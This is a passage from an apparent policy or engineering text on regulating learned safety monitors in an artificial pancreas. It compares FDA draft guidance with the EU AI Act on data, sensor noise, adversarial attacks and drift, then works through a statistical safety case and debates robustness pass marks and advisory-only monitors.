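| Limit | FDA draft guidance (recommended) | AI Act (required from August 2028) | Left open |
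|---|---|---|---|
| Training and test data | Show that data represent the intended patients, and report results by subgroup | Data must be relevant and sufficiently representative | How many patients and hazards |
| Sensor noise and faults | Test reasonably foreseeable changes in input, according to risk | As much resilience to errors and faults as possible | Type and level of noise, and acceptable loss of recall |
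| Attacks | Do at least malformed-input and penetration tests, and consider adversarial training | Where appropriate, measures against poisoned data and altered inputs | Attacker's knowledge, perturbation budget and pass mark |
| Change after release | Monitor performance and inputs | A monitoring system for the life of the product | How large a decline requires action |

The FDA comes closest to setting a number in its advice on data, which suggests that at least three geographically diverse US sites may be appropriate for clinical testing. A test of 100 patients at each of three sites could still easily include no one with a condition that affects 1 person in 200. Manufacturers need enough patients in a subgroup for a statistical test only if they make a specific claim about that group. But the FDA also wants a confidence interval with every performance figure, which would show when a result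 rests on too few patients.

The FDA's most useful advice on noise is to process test data only in ways that match real use, so a maker should not remove poor recordings that the device would have to handle. The FDA also lists the patient's activity among the conditions to describe. But the draft does not require tests with recorded movement noise, slow drift or pressure on the sensor, so a maker could add mild Gaussian noise to clean recordings and call the result a robustness test.

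The gap is wider for attacks. The two minimum tests, fuzzing and penetration testing, target ordinary software flaws. Fuzzing sends a device malformed data, such as text in place of a number, and penetration testers try to break into the system. A monitor could pass a fuzz test and still accept a false reading of 125 mg/dL when true glucose is 60, because 125 is a valid input. The FDA names altered inputs and poisoned data as threats. It suggests adversarial training and strict input checks against altered inputs, and asks makers to explain any loss of accuracy. It does not specify an adaptive attack, the kind that defeated many published defences.

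Whether a manufacturer must monitor a device for drift after release depends on the route to market. The FDA generally does not require a monitoring plan for a 510(k) device unless a special control for that device type includes one. It can require one through a De Novo special control or as a condition of premarket approval. In the EU, the Medical Device Regulation requires manufacturers to collect and review data on their devices in use, and to report at least once a year for class III devices.

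Even a careful plan may not reveal a decline in recall. Suppose the maker investigates whenever the monitor misses at least 4 of 100 dangerous events. This rule would catch a drop in recall from 99% to 95% about 74% of the time, and would cause a needless investigation only 2% of the time if recall stayed at 99%. But someone has to find and confirm those 100 events, and the log has no alarm for the ones the monitor missed. Missing readings, average glucose and the number of flags per day are easier to track because the maker doesn't need to know which flags were correct.

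### A worked safety argument

Suppose a maker adds a learned monitor to the artificial pancreas in the earlier example, whose controller issues one dangerous command per ten years of use. The monitor can withhold insulin but cannot add any. In simulations, it catches all 3,000 dangerous commands. In a trial, 300 patients use it for three months each, or 75 years in total. The controller issues seven dangerous commands, and the monitor catches them all. The monitor also stops insulin needlessly about once a week per patient.

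| Claim | Evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| The monitor addresses a real risk | Hazard analysis and recall notices | Strong |
| It catches the simulated faults | 3,000 caught, none missed | Strong for those faults |
| It catches dangerous commands in real use | 7 caught, none missed | Weak |
| Needless stops do little harm | About 3,900 stops, with glucose recorded after each | Strong for similar patients |
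| It fails independently of the controller | Separate processor, but the same sensor | Weak |
| It tolerates sensor noise and faults | Tests with recorded noise, drift and gaps | Moderate |
| Attackers cannot defeat it | Authenticated radio link and adaptive attack tests | Good for forged messages, weak for a compromised sensor |
| It will still work after retraining | Authorised change plan with fresh test data | Moderate |

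With 95% confidence, the miss rate is at most 0.1% based on the 3,000 simulated commands, but at most 35% based on the seven real ones in the trial. For 100,000 users, that means up to 10 missed dangerous commands a year based on the simulations, or up to 3,500 based on the trial. The true number may well be close to the simulation figure, but only if the simulator produces the failures that happen in real life, in roughly the right proportions. The maker can support this assumption by replaying the seven real cases in the simulator, though seven cases cannot cover many kinds of failure.

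A larger trial would add evidence slowly. To observe 300 dangerous commands, the maker would need 3,000 years of use, or 12,000 patients for three months, which is impractical before approval. After approval, 100,000 users would accumulate that much use in under two weeks, but confirming what happened to each of them would be difficult. A staged release with finger-prick tests after suspicious events could supply some of this evidence while few people are at risk.

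Data from more patients would not correct errors in the sensor that the monitor shares with the insulin controller. If false readings cause a tenth of the dangerous commands, the maker can claim at most a tenfold reduction in those commands unless the maker adds a separate check, such as the record of delivered insulin.

The maker could also attribute most of the risk reduction to an override layer of fixed rules, which are easier to test, and present the learned monitor as an addition. It would then mainly have to show that the monitor does no harm. The 3,900 needless stops are good evidence for assessing this, and the claim does not depend on a recall figure from seven events. However, the fixed rules would still read the same sensor as the monitor.

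### Should regulators set pass marks for robustness?

US regulators already set accuracy requirements, called special controls, for a CGM that feeds an automated insulin system. For readings below 70 mg/dL, the maker must show with 95% confidence that more than 85% are within 15 mg/dL of a laboratory-grade blood measurement. Supporters of pass marks can argue that the monitor that uses those readings should face a comparable test. Without one, each maker chooses its own noise level and success criteria, so nobody can compare two products. A company that tests thoroughly and reports a loss of recall may also look worse than one that does little testing.

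Opponents reply that one number cannot suit every device. A false alarm takes a minute of a hospital nurse's time, but it may cause a pump user to miss a needed dose. They also argue that makers would train their models to pass the official test, and that a real attacker could exceed any fixed perturbation budget.

These objections are stronger for attacks than for noise. Engineers can measure how sensors err on real patients, so a regulator could build a standard set of drifts, gaps and pressure errors and require a minimum recall on it at a stated false alarm rate. Attackers, however, change their methods in response to the test, so for attacks a regulator could fix the procedure instead. Testers who know the model and its threshold would try several adaptive attacks and publish the detector's recall under them. The AI Act allows for this, because it requires the Commission to encourage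 benchmarks and methods for measuring robustness.

### Should a learned monitor only advise?

A cautious regulator could allow a learned monitor to warn people but not to change a dose. A false alarm would then disturb the wearer without directly altering treatment, and a person could consider information the model lacks, such as a recent meal. There is also a lack of evidence from patients to justify giving the monitor more authority.

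But a warning helps only if the wearer responds to it. If wearers sleep through 30% of alarms, a monitor with 99% recall can prevent at most 69% of the harm. Low glucose also causes confusion, so the wearers in most danger may be the least able to act. Hospital studies of alarm fatigue suggest that needless alarms make people even less likely to respond. An advisory role therefore reduces the risk from false alarms but also reduces the benefit a maker can claim.

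A monitor should arguably be allowed to withhold insulin for a short time but never to add any. Some pumps already withhold insulin when they forecast low glucose. Suppose a person receives 1 unit of background insulin an hour, and each unit lowers glucose by 40 mg/dL. Stopping the insulin needlessly for half an hour would leave glucose about 20 mg/dL higher than planned, which the controller can correct later. But an unneeded maximum dose could cause a seizure before anyone noticed.

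Repeated stops are more dangerous because a person with type 1 diabetes who goes many hours without insulin can develop ketoacidosis, a life-threatening build-up of acid in the blood. A faulty sensor or an attacker could trigger one stop after another, so the limit on total stopping time has to be a fixed rule that the learned model cannot override.
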